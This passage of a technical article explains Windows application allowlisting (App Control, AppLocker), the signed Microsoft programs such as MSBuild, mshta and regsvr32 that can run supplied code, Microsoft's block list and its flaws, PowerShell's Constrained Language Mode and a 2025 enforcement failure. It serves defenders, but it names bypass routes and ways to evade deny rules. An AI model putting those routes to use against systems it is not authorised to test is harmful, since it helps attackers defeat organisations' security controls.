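Microsoft has had to decide whether running unapproved code through a permitted program counts as a flaw in its product. In September 2018, it first published its security servicing criteria for Windows. Under these criteria, Microsoft commits in principle to issuing an update or guidance when a flaw is severe enough and defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature. The boundaries include those between users, between ordinary programs and the kernel, and around certain sandboxes.

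Microsoft lists App Control as a security feature. Its stated goal is to allow only code that conforms to the device's policy to run, including scripts run by enlightened Windows script hosts (those written to check scripts with App Control and apply the result). Microsoft excludes bypasses that use applications the policy permits or that require administrator rights.

Microsoft gives AppLocker a lower status, classing it as "defence in depth", a category for features that give some protection but may be limited by design. Microsoft's *AppLocker* says the feature is "not considered a defensible Windows security feature". Microsoft has no plan to service bypasses of AppLocker, though it does still release security fixes for it.

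Microsoft does fix some App Control bypasses. Fortinet's *Microsoft Windows Defender Application Control CVE-2022-21906 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* records a security update for one. Fortinet's *Microsoft Device Guard Code Integrity Policy CVE-2017-0219 Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* describes an earlier, less clear-cut case, in which a flaw let an attacker inject code into a trusted PowerShell process. PowerShell is a permitted application on many machines, but it is also an enlightened host, so the goal covers its scripts. The criteria are probably best read as covering a flaw that makes PowerShell ignore the policy, but not a permitted program doing its normal job.

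In terms of the earlier argument, Microsoft guarantees that only programs in *A* will load, but makes no general promise about what those programs can then do. According to its guidance on script enforcement, an administrator who allows an unenlightened host, as many Python engines are, will "implicitly allow all scripts run through that host". Under the criteria, a security feature should have no by-design limitation that prevents it from achieving its goal. App Control meets that standard only because Microsoft defined the goal narrowly enough to exclude permitted interpreters.

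There is a good case for the exclusion. When Python runs a Python script, nothing has malfunctioned, and an update that prevented it would leave the customer without a working copy of Python. Microsoft also can't repair every other company's interpreter or know which ones a customer needs. If it treated each one as a flaw in App Control, it would be promising something it couldn't deliver. The exclusion for administrators has a similar basis, since they can turn off security features anyway. (Signed policies make this harder, but Microsoft doesn't promise to fix every way around them.)

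The case is weaker for programs that few customers would expect to run code, and that a broad publisher rule permits without their noticing. One example is BGInfo, a Microsoft utility that displays information about a computer on its desktop background. Older versions provided a way to bypass App Control. Microsoft recommends blocking those versions and says the latest one fixes the problem. So Microsoft can sometimes fix a permitted program, even though its criteria don't require it to.

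### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the interpreter *u* from the allowlist *A*, and organisations that don't need *u* should do that. Where they do need it, the argument still depends on three facts: the user can give *u* any input, *u* can behave as any program, and *u*'s process has permission to do something harmful. Changing any one of them is a separate remedy.

An organisation can restrict the interpreter *u* to scripts on an approved list. This restores default deny, but only if the interpreter checks each script against the list and enforces the result. Microsoft gives Perl scripts and Office macros as examples of code that AppLocker doesn't control. The interpreter also has to check code from other sources, such as commands that a user types directly. Even then, somebody has to approve each new script, which is impractical for people who write scripts all day.

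Another option is to restrict the language. PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode, for example, blocks features that could run arbitrary code. Anderson's second volume proposed something stricter for database queries. Users would refer to data only by name and call only the functions their work required. They could not combine these into complex functions or reach an ordinary programming language. However, legitimate users may need the features that such a design removes.

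For people who had to write programs, Anderson suggested allowing only approved languages, such as FORTRAN, with software that checked every use of data as the program ran. The main danger was that a program might write processor instructions past the end of an array and then execute them. A mistake in the implementation of any restricted language can likewise give the user back every capability the designers removed.

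The remaining remedy is to limit what the interpreter can reach, for example with a sandbox. The interpreter can still run any code, without anyone reading or approving it first, but that code can open only certain files and contact only certain network addresses. The kernel can enforce these limits without relying on the interpreter, because a program in any language has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. This comes much closer to Anderson's demand for a check on every access. But the code can still misuse whatever access it has left, so a script that needs to update customer records can also fill them with false data.

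## Trusted programs that run other code, and the lists that block them

An administrator who wants to keep interpreters off an allowlist first has to find them. PowerShell and Python are obvious, but Windows and Microsoft's developer tools include dozens of other signed programs that will run code somebody else supplies. Many are hard to spot because their names and purposes don't suggest that they can do this.

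### How the code gets in

General script hosts are the easiest of these trusted programs to recognise. Windows Script Host (wscript.exe) runs scripts in VBScript and JScript, two older Microsoft languages. Administrators use such scripts for routine jobs like connecting network drives when somebody signs in. A related program, mshta, runs HTML applications, which look like web pages but work outside the browser. *Signed, Trusted, Abused*, an article from a company that sells application control software, ranks mshta among the programs attackers have abused most to run scripts.

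Build tools and compilers turn source code into finished programs. CISA's *Disable or Restrict Microsoft Build Engine (MSBuild.exe) (CM0130)* (2025), a guide from the US government's cyber security agency, explains that MSBuild compiles code for .NET and other platforms, either by itself or within Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. A project file can define extra build steps, and a developer can write those steps as source code that MSBuild compiles and runs during the build. Whoever writes the project file can therefore make MSBuild run anything. According to CISA, attackers have used MSBuild to install remote access tools and steal passwords without leaving an obvious malicious program on the disk.

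Debuggers help developers find out why a program misbehaves. WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger for Windows, can pause another program and read or change its memory. It can write new processor instructions into that memory, and the program runs them when it resumes. The launch check doesn't catch these instructions because it has already approved both programs and neither file has changed. The DOS debugger from the 1980s allowed much the same thing.

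Other programs load a library that the user names. Regsvr32 registers a library with Windows so that other software can find its components. To do this, it loads the library and calls a function inside it, which can contain any code. App Control and AppLocker can both block an unapproved library, though AppLocker's DLL rules are off by default. Regsvr32 also accepts small script files called scriptlets, so checking libraries doesn't cover everything it can run. The French government's cyber security agency, ANSSI (2017), recommended that AppLocker's allow rules exclude both regsvr32 and InstallUtil, which runs the installation code inside .NET programs.

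System utilities that process scriptable files are the hardest interpreters to spot. Administrators use WMIC, a command-line tool, to look up a computer's hardware, settings and running processes. It can format the results with a stylesheet, a file that describes how to lay out data. Stylesheets can contain embedded scripts, which WMIC runs. An administrator reviewing WMIC would need to know this to realise that the reporting tool is also an interpreter.

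The Windows Subsystem for Linux provides a Linux environment with its own shells and interpreters. *Signed, Trusted, Abused* describes it as operating partly outside the Windows security model, so a policy that restricts Windows programs may not restrict Linux programs.

### MITRE's categories

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. Security teams use it to compare attacks and plan defences. Most trusted programs that run other code come under one of three ATT&CK categories. "Command and Scripting Interpreter" covers the abuse of shells and scripting languages. The other two categories cover proxy execution, in which a trusted program runs the attacker's code. "Trusted Developer Utilities Proxy Execution" covers programming tools, and "System Binary Proxy Execution" covers signed programs that mostly come with the operating system.

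| What supplies the code | Example | Similar programs | ATT&CK category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | wscript | cscript, PowerShell | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| A project file or source code | MSBuild | csi and fsi, which run C# and F# | Trusted Developer Utilities Proxy Execution |
| Commands to a debugger | WinDbg | cdb, ntsd | Trusted Developer Utilities Proxy Execution |
| A named library | regsvr32 | InstallUtil, rundll32 | System Binary Proxy Execution |
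| A scriptable data file | WMIC | infdefaultinstall, which follows setup files | XSL Script Processing for WMIC, System Binary Proxy Execution for infdefaultinstall |

The match is rough because ATT&CK sorts techniques by how attackers use them. For example, it puts mshta under System Binary Proxy Execution, although mshta is a script host. The categories are still useful for monitoring. Elastic, which makes security software, files one of its MSBuild alerts under the developer-tools category. The alert triggers when Windows Explorer or a Windows management service starts MSBuild, since developers don't usually start builds either way.

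*Execution Prevention*, one of the defences listed in MITRE's ATT&CK, suggests allowing only digitally signed or pre-approved applications and treats script blocking as a separate measure. The separation makes sense because a rule that accepts any valid signature would permit every program in the table.

### What LOLBAS includes

The LOLBAS Project keeps the best-known public catalogue of such programs on Windows. It began in 2018 and now has well over a hundred entries. An early version of its definition admitted software from any "reputable" vendor or open-source group. By September 2018, LOLBAS's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* (2018) had narrowed this to Microsoft-signed files, whether they came with Windows or from Microsoft's website.

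A file must also have "unexpected" functionality. The project does not document a program's intended uses, except those that bypass application allowlisting. Without this exception, it would exclude some of the most important cases, such as MSBuild, which is working as intended when it runs the steps in a project file. The later LOLBAS criteria also require the functionality to be useful to a red team (people hired to imitate attackers) or an APT ("advanced persistent threat", a skilled and patient attacker such as an intelligence service).

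The project lists programs that can run or compile code, but also programs that can do things such as transfer files, steal credentials or record keystrokes. The number of entries therefore overstates the number of ways around an allowlist, since a program that can only download files doesn't provide one.

The catalogue is also incomplete. Pentera (2023), a company that sells security testing, searched for new candidates and found 12. A separate Pentera article, *The LOL Isn't So Funny When It Bites You in the BAS*, raises the theoretical possibility that third-party software could serve the same purposes, and suggests Zoom, Slack and the Python editor PyCharm. acebond's *Getting Started with Windows Defender Application Control WDAC* gives a concrete example, the text editor Sublime Text 3, which comes with Python. An organisation that approves the editor has also approved an interpreter,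 even if Python isn't on its list. acebond advises reviewing all approved software for scripting features, then accepting the risk, removing the program or, where possible, removing the feature.

### Microsoft's recommended block list

Microsoft publishes a shorter, narrower list of programs that an attacker could use to get around App Control. It recommends blocking them unless an organisation specifically needs them. Much of the information comes from outside researchers who report bypasses to Microsoft, which credits them by name. The Australian government's Essential Eight requires organisations to apply the list at the upper two of its three maturity levels.

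The list comes as a ready-made App Control policy. A policy with only deny rules would block everything, because nothing in it would allow any program to run. Microsoft therefore includes rules that allow all files, and the deny rules override them. Microsoft's *Guidance on Creating WDAC Deny Policies* explains how such a policy works beside an allowlist. For example, one base policy might allow everything that Microsoft signs, while a second blocks WMIC but allows everything else. A file has to pass both policies to run. The second blocks WMIC, the first blocks an unknown program from the internet, and Microsoft's other programs pass both.

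Keeping the allowlist and the block list as separate policies matters because an administrator who merges them without removing the block list's "allow all" rules will block only the listed programs. Similarly, an organisation that deploys the block list without an allowlist permits everything except a few dozen files. In *Important Notes and Tips about WDAC policies*, spynetgirl explains that the "allow all" rules turn an allowlist into a deny list.

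#### How a rule recognises a blocked program

The deny rules identify most of the listed programs by the original file name stored inside each one, often together with a range of versions, so renaming mshta on the disk does not avoid the block. *Signed, Trusted, Abused* points out that the stored name is easy to change with a free editing tool. The altered copy no longer matches the deny rule, but the change also invalidates Microsoft's signature, so the copy no longer matches a publisher rule that allows Microsoft's software. App Control then blocks it by default unless another rule allows it.

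So the deny rule mainly has to stop genuine copies, and the stored name works well for that. An altered copy is dangerous only if something else allows it, such as the "allow all" rule in a policy deployed alone, or a path rule for a folder that ordinary users can write to.

According to Microsoft, a deny rule with both a minimum and a maximum version blocks those two versions and everything between them. If the rule has only a minimum, App Control blocks that version and everything *older*, the opposite of what most people would expect. For example, the rule for BGInfo, a desktop-background utility whose older versions provided a bypass, gives 4.21 as the minimum and no maximum, so it blocks version 4.21 and earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 4.22.

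Some entries also depend on the version of Windows. The policy includes rules for several system libraries that had flaws in older releases, and administrators should pick the rules for their release, according to a comment in the policy. The libraries in release 1903 already have the fix and don't need blocking.

The policy blocks particular PowerShell files with dozens of hash rules, presumably because blocking every version would disable a tool that many organisations need. Microsoft generally advises against hashes in deny rules, since an attacker can change a file slightly to get a new hash. Hashes work better here because changing a PowerShell file would also invalidate its signature.

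#### Where developers work

Microsoft recommends blocking MSBuild on ordinary employees' computers but allowing it on machines where people build .NET programs. Because disabling MSBuild would harm organisations that use Visual Studio or compile .NET code from source, CISA similarly suggests limiting it to the people who need it and monitoring each use. CISA also warns administrators to watch dotnet, another developer tool, because it can start the same build engine.

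The same problem applies to debuggers and to the programs that run C# and F# code, which programmers need for much of their work. Under App Control, an exception for one developer also covers anyone else who signs in to the same computer, including an attacker with a stolen password. AppLocker can limit the exception to particular users, but that doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the developer's account. Developers' machines are therefore the hardest to protect with a block list, and they often hold source code and passwords for other systems.

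Smart App Control, Microsoft's allowlisting feature for home users, enforces the recommended block rules with a few exceptions so that existing software keeps working. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Microsoft recommended block rules* (15 May 2019) also left room for exceptions, encouraging administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs that weren't in use.

Organisations can also restrict a program without blocking it entirely. In 2026, Microsoft began recommending that they stop mshta from making outbound network connections. Old HTML applications that don't need the network can still run. A malicious one can't use mshta to fetch more code or send out the data it finds, but it can still damage local files.

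### How the list has grown

Microsoft's recommended block list had 22 names in May 2019, according to a copy that harlan4096 posted to a forum in *Microsoft recommended block rules*. By 13 May 2022 it had 41, including all 22 earlier names, according to the copy in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022).

The list grew faster than the number of separate dangers, because seven of the 19 additions belong to products already on it. Three are MSBuild libraries, and four are parts of the Windows Subsystem for Linux, whose bash program and main service library Microsoft had listed by 2019. But the additions also include wscript and its command-line version, cscript, which are about the most obvious script hosts in Windows and weren't among the 22 names in 2019. Neither list includes regsvr32, perhaps because App Control already checks the libraries it loads.

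*ACSC E8 Nov 2023-ML2 App control-Microsoft app blocklist*, a help page from the Windows device management company Devicie, includes a more recent copy of the policy. In October 2025, this copy had rules for at least 50 different files. The additions include InstallUtil and a flawed older version of the program that Intune uses to install software. Administrators often designate that program as a managed installer, and *Signed, Trusted, Abused* explains that attackers could then exploit the flaw to get around App Control.

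The figure of 50 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because it comes from the policy itself, while they come from lists Microsoft published for people to read. The policy includes, for instance, system libraries that need blocking only on old releases of Windows. Still, the list has clearly more than doubled since 2019. Many of the added programs were already in Windows, but Microsoft listed them after researchers found new uses for them or after it decided that a known use was serious enough.

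### The Varonis finding

In July 2025, *Copy-Paste Pitfalls*, by the security company Varonis, reported a mistake in the list's version numbers. Many of the deny rules were supposed to cover every version from zero up to the maximum. A Windows file version has four parts, each a 16-bit number, so the highest value for each part is 2<sup>16</sup> − 1, or 65535. These rules had 65355 instead, apparently because somebody swapped a 3 and a 5. Varonis describes them as AppLocker rules, but the one it reproduces is in App Control's format.

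No real version of these programs has a number near 65355, so the rules still blocked genuine copies. An attacker could evade a deny rule by changing a program's version to a number above the mistaken limit. But this would also break the program's signature, so a policy that allows only signed programs would still block it. Varonis therefore says the flaw isn't critical. Microsoft corrected its page after the report.

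The correct version number would have made little difference to such an attacker. Someone who can edit a file's stored version can edit its stored name with the same tool, and a rule for bash won't match a file with a different stored name. The typing error added a second way around a rule that already had an easier one, and both work only if some other rule allows the altered file.

The mistake survived for a long time. An administrator testing the policy would start bash, see that Windows blocked it, and conclude that the rule worked. Only a test with an edited file, or a careful look at the number, would have revealed the problem. An older rule for bash, which CIAOPS's *Implementing Windows Defender Application Control WDAC Part 4* (2021) reproduces, has the correct 65535 in a different format. Microsoft probably introduced the error when it rewrote the rules to give both a minimum and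 a maximum.

Correcting the original also doesn't correct the copies. Devicie's page still had 65355 in October 2025, three months after the report. The page seems to have a more serious problem too. Devicie says the policy enforces application control in block mode, but the policy text has audit mode turned on. If an administrator used that text unchanged, Windows would log the dangerous programs that ran but wouldn't block them.

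### Whether the block list is worth having

An allowlist is supposed to spare administrators from needing to know every dangerous program in advance. When its rules are broad and a block list handles the exceptions, administrators must again know which of the allowed programs are dangerous. For example, a policy that permits everything Microsoft signs except 50 files also permits any Microsoft-signed interpreter that nobody has reported yet.

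Blocking most interpreters isn't enough against a determined attacker, who needs only one. If a publisher rule allows 51 usable interpreters and the block list contains 50 of them, an attacker who knows about the last one can still run any computation that the others could. Pentera's search suggests that a company can find unlisted programs if it spends some time looking, and a well-funded attacker presumably can too.

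Many attackers are less resourceful, though, and rely on programs that others have already documented. Blocking those programs stops the attack or forces the attacker to find another way, which may take time and attract attention. It causes little disruption on a machine where nobody uses a debugger or a compiler. Microsoft does the research and writes the rules, so the administrator mainly has to test them and install the updates. An organisation that already allows all of Microsoft's software should use the list.

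*Signed, Trusted, Abused* makes the stronger claim that, with both lists in place, getting past a deny rule doesn't matter much because the program still has to match an allow rule. This is true of an altered file, because the change invalidates its signature. But a broad publisher rule still allows a genuine Microsoft program that isn't on the block list.

Narrower allow rules deal with this problem more directly. An office worker's computer needs Word but not WinDbg, and if no rule allows WinDbg, the administrator doesn't have to know that debuggers are dangerous. Allow rules can also exclude old versions. A rule that allows only BGInfo 4.22 and later blocks the flawed versions without a separate deny rule.

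Administrators can write narrow rules only up to a point, because Windows itself includes hundreds of signed programs and scripts for administration and development. A reasonable compromise is to write narrow rules for optional software, such as developer tools, and use Microsoft's block list for the programs that come with Windows. Somebody still has to check other companies' software for built-in interpreters, because that list won't include the copy of Python inside a text editor.

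## How Windows script hosts ask before running code

A block list doesn't help with an interpreter that an organisation needs. If administrators use PowerShell every day, the policy has to allow it, and the launch check won't examine the scripts PowerShell runs. Microsoft addresses this by building a second check into the interpreter. Before PowerShell runs a script, it checks with App Control whether the policy approves that file. An interpreter that does this is called an enlightened script host.

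### The exchange, step by step

Suppose a user writes hello.ps1, a one-line PowerShell script that prints "Hello" by calling a function in .NET. The computer enforces an App Control policy that allows PowerShell but not this file. When the user runs the script in a recent version of PowerShell, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The kernel checks PowerShell's program file, which the policy allows, and PowerShell starts.
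2. PowerShell opens hello.ps1 for reading.
3. PowerShell calls a function in a Windows library, passing it the open file and an identifier that shows which host is asking.
4. The function evaluates the file against the policy and returns one of three answers: allowed, blocked, or run with restrictions. Windows logs the answer.
5. PowerShell runs the script normally, refuses to run it, or runs it with restrictions.

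The kernel enforces only the first step. Microsoft calls the rest a "handshake" and says the script host handles enforcement. The kernel refuses to load an unapproved compiled program, so none of its code runs. But PowerShell already has the text of the script when it checks whether the script may run. If its developers had left out this check, or written PowerShell to ignore the result, hello.ps1 would run.

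When the policy doesn't allow a script, Windows logs it as "blocked", even though the host may have run it with restrictions. An investigator can't tell from that entry alone whether the script did anything.

The host has to open the file before asking about it. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmless script approved and then replace it before the host reads it. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* tells developers to ask only about files the host has open, never to store the answer, and to assume the approval ends when the host closes the file.

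For App Control to approve a script by its signature, the policy must allow the signer, and the computer must have the signer's root certificate in its store of trusted roots. Programs don't need the root certificate to be there. So if an organisation signs its own software with an internal certificate but forgets to install the root on some laptops, its programs will run there but its scripts won't count as approved.

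### The older and newer queries

Windows has two generations of the function that hosts call. The older one, WldpGetLockdownPolicy (WLDP stands for Windows Lockdown Policy), has been available since Windows 10. According to Microsoft, a host can call it for the whole system or for a particular file, and it returns whether a policy is off, in audit mode or enforced. If the result for a file is "enforced", PowerShell treats the file as not allowed by the policy and runs it in Constrained Language Mode, a restricted form of PowerShell.

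The newer function, WldpCanExecuteFile, requires Windows 11 build 22621 or later and returns the three answers in the example. Microsoft defines them for developers:

- "Allowed" means that the host should run the code normally.
- "Blocked" means that it shouldn't run the code at all.
- "Require sandbox" means that the code fails the policy, but the host may run it in a restricted mode. A host that has no such mode should refuse to run it.

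PowerShell's restricted mode limits which language features a script can use, but it doesn't add limits on which files or network addresses the process can reach, so the word "sandbox" is misleading.

PowerShell has used the newer function since version 7.3, according to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*. It still uses the older one to check whether the system has a policy, and to check individual files when the newer one isn't available. The newer function lets a policy block a script outright, whereas earlier versions of PowerShell could only restrict it.

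A program may receive a script over the network and hold it only in memory rather than in a file. The newer generation therefore includes companion functions that check code in memory or in a stream, such as the one documented in Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteBuffer function (wldp.h)*. A host has to use them wherever it accepts code in those forms, or that code will go unchecked.

The newer functions are also easier for other companies to adopt. For the older function, Microsoft names only its own hosts: VBScript, Windows Script Host, PowerShell, Internet Explorer and Windows Installer. The newer functions have a general identifier for any host that lacks a specific one, so the developers of a Python or Java engine could use them.

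AppLocker has no equivalent function. Microsoft explains that PowerShell instead creates two temporary scripts and tries to run them to see whether AppLocker is enforcing script rules. If AppLocker blocks them, PowerShell switches to Constrained Language Mode. This indirect check worked for years.

### What each host does with the answer

Each host enforces the policy itself, so the same unapproved code can be treated very differently depending on which host runs it. The table shows what happens under an enforced App Control policy with script enforcement on (the default).

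| Host | What it checks | What happens to an unapproved script |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Each script and module | Runs in Constrained Language Mode; version 7.3 or later can also block it |
| Windows Script Host (wscript and cscript) | Each script | The host blocks it |
| mshta and MSXML | Whether a policy with script enforcement is active | The host blocks all code, approved or not, even if the policy is only in audit mode |
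| cmd, which runs batch files | Nothing | Runs, but any program it starts has to pass the launch check |
| Many Python and Java engines | Nothing | Runs normally |

MSXML is a Windows library for processing XML files, some of which can contain scripts, and mshta is the program that runs HTML applications. Both follow the simplest and safest rule, which is to block all scripts whenever a policy is on, even one that is supposed only to log. This prevents an attacker from using either to run code, but it also stops an organisation's own HTML applications from working.

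An audit policy can also change how PowerShell behaves. If a computer has one enforced policy and another with script enforcement turned on, commands that a user types run in Constrained Language Mode, even if the second policy is in audit mode. For script files, PowerShell 7.4 and later can log what the restrictions would have blocked without blocking it. This helps because, as Microsoft admits, it can be hard to work out why a script has failed in Constrained Language Mode.

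Unlike AppLocker's script rules, App Control doesn't cover batch files, which is a significant gap. Microsoft recommends blocking cmd if nobody needs it, or allowing it only when particular programs start it. *April 30, 2026—KB5083631 (OS Builds 26200.8328 and 26100.8328) Preview* (2026) adds an optional mode that prevents changes to a batch file, such as added commands, while it runs. Administrators can turn this mode on in the Windows registry or require it through an App Control policy, but it doesn't control which batch files may start.

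An administrator can switch off script enforcement for a policy. App Control then still checks programs and libraries, but the hosts no longer restrict scripts. Switching off script enforcement doesn't affect App Control's separate allowlist for COM objects, which are Windows components that programs and scripts can call.

### Constrained Language Mode

PowerShell is useful to administrators partly because it gives them access to nearly everything in Windows. A script can call .NET, and through it the Windows API, so it can do almost anything a compiled program can. Constrained Language Mode is supposed to prevent this while leaving enough of the language for everyday administration.

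In the example, the policy doesn't approve hello.ps1, so the script may run in this mode. It then fails with an error, because it calls a .NET function that isn't on PowerShell's approved list. Printing a word is harmless, and the user could do it with an ordinary PowerShell command. But many other .NET functions can reach arbitrary parts of Windows, so PowerShell allows calls only to the types that Microsoft has approved. (A type in .NET is a kind of object, together with the functions that work on it.)

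Microsoft lists 20 restrictions in all. Several close other routes to the same place:

- **Compiling new code.** The Add-Type command compiles source code in languages such as C# and loads the result into PowerShell. An attacker could use it to build a new program inside an approved one, so the restricted mode disables it.
- **Defining classes.** PowerShell scripts can define their own types with the "class" keyword. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) explains that these are effectively C# definitions, so leaving the keyword available would undo much of the benefit of disabling Add-Type.
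- **COM objects.** These can also expose basic Windows functions, and Microsoft says that nobody is likely to have hardened many of them against attack. PowerShell allows scripts to use only approved ones.
- **Turning text into code.** The Invoke-Expression command takes a piece of text and runs it. PowerShell can't tell where the text came from, so it always runs the text with restrictions, even when a trusted script issues the command.

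If an approved maintenance script reads commands from a text file and passes them to Invoke-Expression, the commands don't get the script's privileges.

#### Trusted modules and untrusted callers

A PowerShell session often contains both trusted and untrusted code. Microsoft signs the modules (packages of commands) that come with Windows, so a policy that allows signed Windows files lets these modules use the full language. A user who types commands into the same session is restricted. The user must be able to call the modules' commands without gaining their privileges.

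Suppose an approved module offers a command that restarts a service. The module also contains a helper function that can run any text as code with full privileges. The module's author meant only the restart command to use the helper. If the user could call the helper directly, they could run any code they liked.

PowerShell tries to keep users from reaching a module's private functions by making the module list its public functions by name. Developers often save time with a wildcard that makes every function public, but under an App Control policy PowerShell rejects some modules that do this and hides functions in others. It also disables the operator that gives users access to a module's private functions and variables.

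PowerShell also has to protect trusted scripts from untrusted code. A script can load a second script into its own workspace, which is called dot-sourcing, so that the two share functions and variables. If a trusted script did this with an untrusted one, the attacker's functions might run with full privileges, so PowerShell blocks dot-sourcing between scripts with different levels of trust. It also hides untrusted functions when trusted code looks up a command. Otherwise, an attacker could define a function with the same name as a command the trusted script uses, and the script could call the attacker's function instead.

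These barriers sometimes stop legitimate work. In one of Microsoft's examples, a trusted command expects a "connection port" object, and the user types the number 22. PowerShell would normally convert the number into the object, but the restricted mode doesn't allow the code that does this, so the command fails. Microsoft's own Defender for Endpoint, which detects attacks on company computers, also needs an exception. Some of its features rely on PowerShell scripts and don't work as expected without suitable rules, so Microsoft tells administrators to add a rule for the certificate that signs those scripts.

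#### How much the restrictions achieve

Scripts in Constrained Language Mode still have variables, loops and functions, so in principle they can carry out any computation. They can also run ordinary PowerShell commands and start any program that passes the launch check. An unapproved script could still delete the user's documents, but it can't directly access the basic Windows functions that attackers need for things like putting processor instructions into memory.

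The mode also depends on a system-wide policy, because a user who turns it on for one PowerShell session can open another without it. In its 2017 article, Microsoft criticises administrators who had tried to enforce the mode with an undocumented setting meant for testing, since an attacker could easily change it back.

According to the article, even with a policy in place, one flaw in a trusted module might let a user inject code or call a private function, and so run any code with the full language. In a 2018 case it describes, PowerShell's ScheduledJob module, which runs jobs at set times, rebuilt saved .NET objects in a way that was vulnerable to attack. Microsoft responded by disabling the whole module when a system-wide policy puts PowerShell in the restricted mode.

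Microsoft allows .NET types by name and denies the rest by default, but most of the other restrictions work more like a block list. Microsoft can disable a feature only after somebody notices that it can run arbitrary code, and the ScheduledJob module shows that Microsoft doesn't always notice in advance.

For tasks that need tighter limits, Microsoft offers Just Enough Administration. An administrator connects remotely to a session with only a few chosen commands, such as one for restarting a particular service, and no direct access to files. This is much closer to a true allowlist, but someone must decide in advance which commands each job requires.

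### The failure in Windows 11 24H2

In 2025, administrators discovered that PowerShell had stopped restricting scripts on computers that relied on AppLocker. Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months* traces the first report to a Stack Exchange user, followed by a discussion on Reddit. Patch My PC, which sells software for updating third-party applications, published an investigation on 27 April.

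Its test used the same one-line greeting as the example above. On a computer running Windows 11 24H2 with AppLocker's script rules enforced, the investigator typed the line into PowerShell, which correctly refused to run it. When the investigator ran the same line from a script file in the same session, PowerShell printed "Hello" with the full language available. Under the same default rules, the previous version of Windows, 23H2, restricted both the typed line and the script. Windows Server 2025, which is based on the same release as 24H2, also had the fault.

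To find the cause, the investigator replaced PowerShell's main library on the 24H2 machine with the copy from 23H2, and the restrictions came back. The newer library called WldpCanExecuteFile before anything else. If the function returned "allowed", PowerShell gave the script the full language without checking further. App Control allowed the script on these computers, so PowerShell never consulted AppLocker, which would have restricted it.

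According to Patch My PC, Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version built into Windows, checks on 24H2 whether the newer function exists and uses it if it does. This explanation is based partly on reverse engineering, and it contradicts Microsoft's documentation, which says that version 5.1 doesn't support the function. However, the experiment with the two libraries makes Patch My PC's explanation fairly convincing.

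The fault was easy to miss because scripts that should have failed worked, and employees rarely report a script that works. An administrator who tested the setting by typing a command would also have seen the restriction applied correctly, since only script files escaped it.

#### Whether Microsoft has fixed it

Microsoft has fixed PowerShell 7, which users install separately from the version in Windows, so that it also checks AppLocker after checking App Control. Microsoft's list of changes for PowerShell 7.5 includes "Fallback to AppLocker after WldpCanExecuteFile", and the release notes reproduced in *PowerShell 7.4.10 has been released* list the same change for the 7.4 series.

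BornCity's *Windows 11 24H2* says that Microsoft fixed the problem in PowerShell 7.6, but installing a new version of PowerShell 7 doesn't repair Windows PowerShell 5.1. The fix for 5.1 seems to have come in the May 2025 security update. Patch My PC tested the updated system, build 26100.4061, and found that the restrictions worked again. Microsoft had apparently changed little in PowerShell itself and corrected the function's return value. For a script that AppLocker restricts, the function now returns "require sandbox", which PowerShell maps to Constrained Language Mode.

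Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced this repair. Microsoft's *May 13, 2025—KB5058411 (OS Build 26100.4061)* (2025) says the update addresses security issues and describes fixes for a microphone that muted itself and an eye-control app that wouldn't start, but it doesn't list a fix for PowerShell or AppLocker. The May update also included the changes from an April preview, but Microsoft's *April 25, 2025—KB5055627(OS Build 26100.3915) Preview* (2025) doesn't list such a fix either.

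The fault is probably fixed on any 24H2 computer with updates from May 2025 or later, but for Windows PowerShell the evidence comes from an outside test. Patch My PC also found that the new behaviour depends on an internal Windows switch being on. An organisation that relies on AppLocker should therefore run a harmless unapproved script from a file on its own computers and check that PowerShell restricts it.

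Patch My PC recommends moving to App Control, which Microsoft also prefers. That would have avoided this fault, because PowerShell did act on App Control's own result. But enforcement would still depend on PowerShell. A future change to the interpreter could just as easily mishandle App Control's result, and the kernel couldn't detect the error.

### What the design can and can't do

If a script host checks with Windows before running each piece of code and follows the result, default deny applies to scripts again. This is valuable because PowerShell is powerful and hard to do without. Linux interpreters can similarly check with the kernel.

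The protection covers only script hosts that check the policy before running code, so allowing any other host allows every script it runs. If a computer has both PowerShell and an ordinary copy of Python, an attacker can avoid the restrictions on PowerShell by writing the same script in Python.

Administrators can't easily tell which script hosts make this check. Microsoft advises them to ask the vendor of each non-Microsoft host. Support may also depend on the version. Microsoft says that Windows PowerShell 5.1 was the first version to support App Control, so a policy that allows an older copy of PowerShell allows a host that doesn't make the check but has the same name as one that does. A publisher rule with a minimum version number would exclude older copies.

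A vendor that adds the check has to apply it to every source of code its interpreter accepts. If the interpreter can't restrict the language safely, it should block whatever the policy doesn't approve, as Windows Script Host does. That would be simpler to build than Constrained Language Mode and easier to get right, but it would make the interpreter almost useless to people who write new code every day. This may be one reason so few general-purpose languages have adopted the check.

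Microsoft is still changing the system. In a March 2026 notice for an online event, Heather_Poulsen promised a "new script enforcement model" that would behave consistently across script hosts and let developers stop using the "vintage" functions. The notice doesn't explain how the model works. Consistent behaviour would make policies easier to test, because administrators would not need to learn a different rule for each host. The model would help with Python only if it also covered interpreters whose developers have never added the check.

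## How Linux lets interpreters ask the kernel about a script

Linux has its own version of the check that Windows script hosts make. Since version 6.14, released in March 2025, interpreters have been able to check whether the kernel would let a particular file run as a program. This is meant to make the two commands in the date example give the same result, so that `sh script.sh` fails if the kernel would block `./script.sh`.

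In *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, Salaün (2024) applies the same aim to Python. A script should get the same verdict whether a user runs it directly, gives its name to Python, feeds the file to Python's standard input or loads it as a module. A secure system should also be able to forbid other methods, such as typing code at Python's prompt or piping it in from another program, because Python can't reliably tell where that code came from.

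### Six years of proposals

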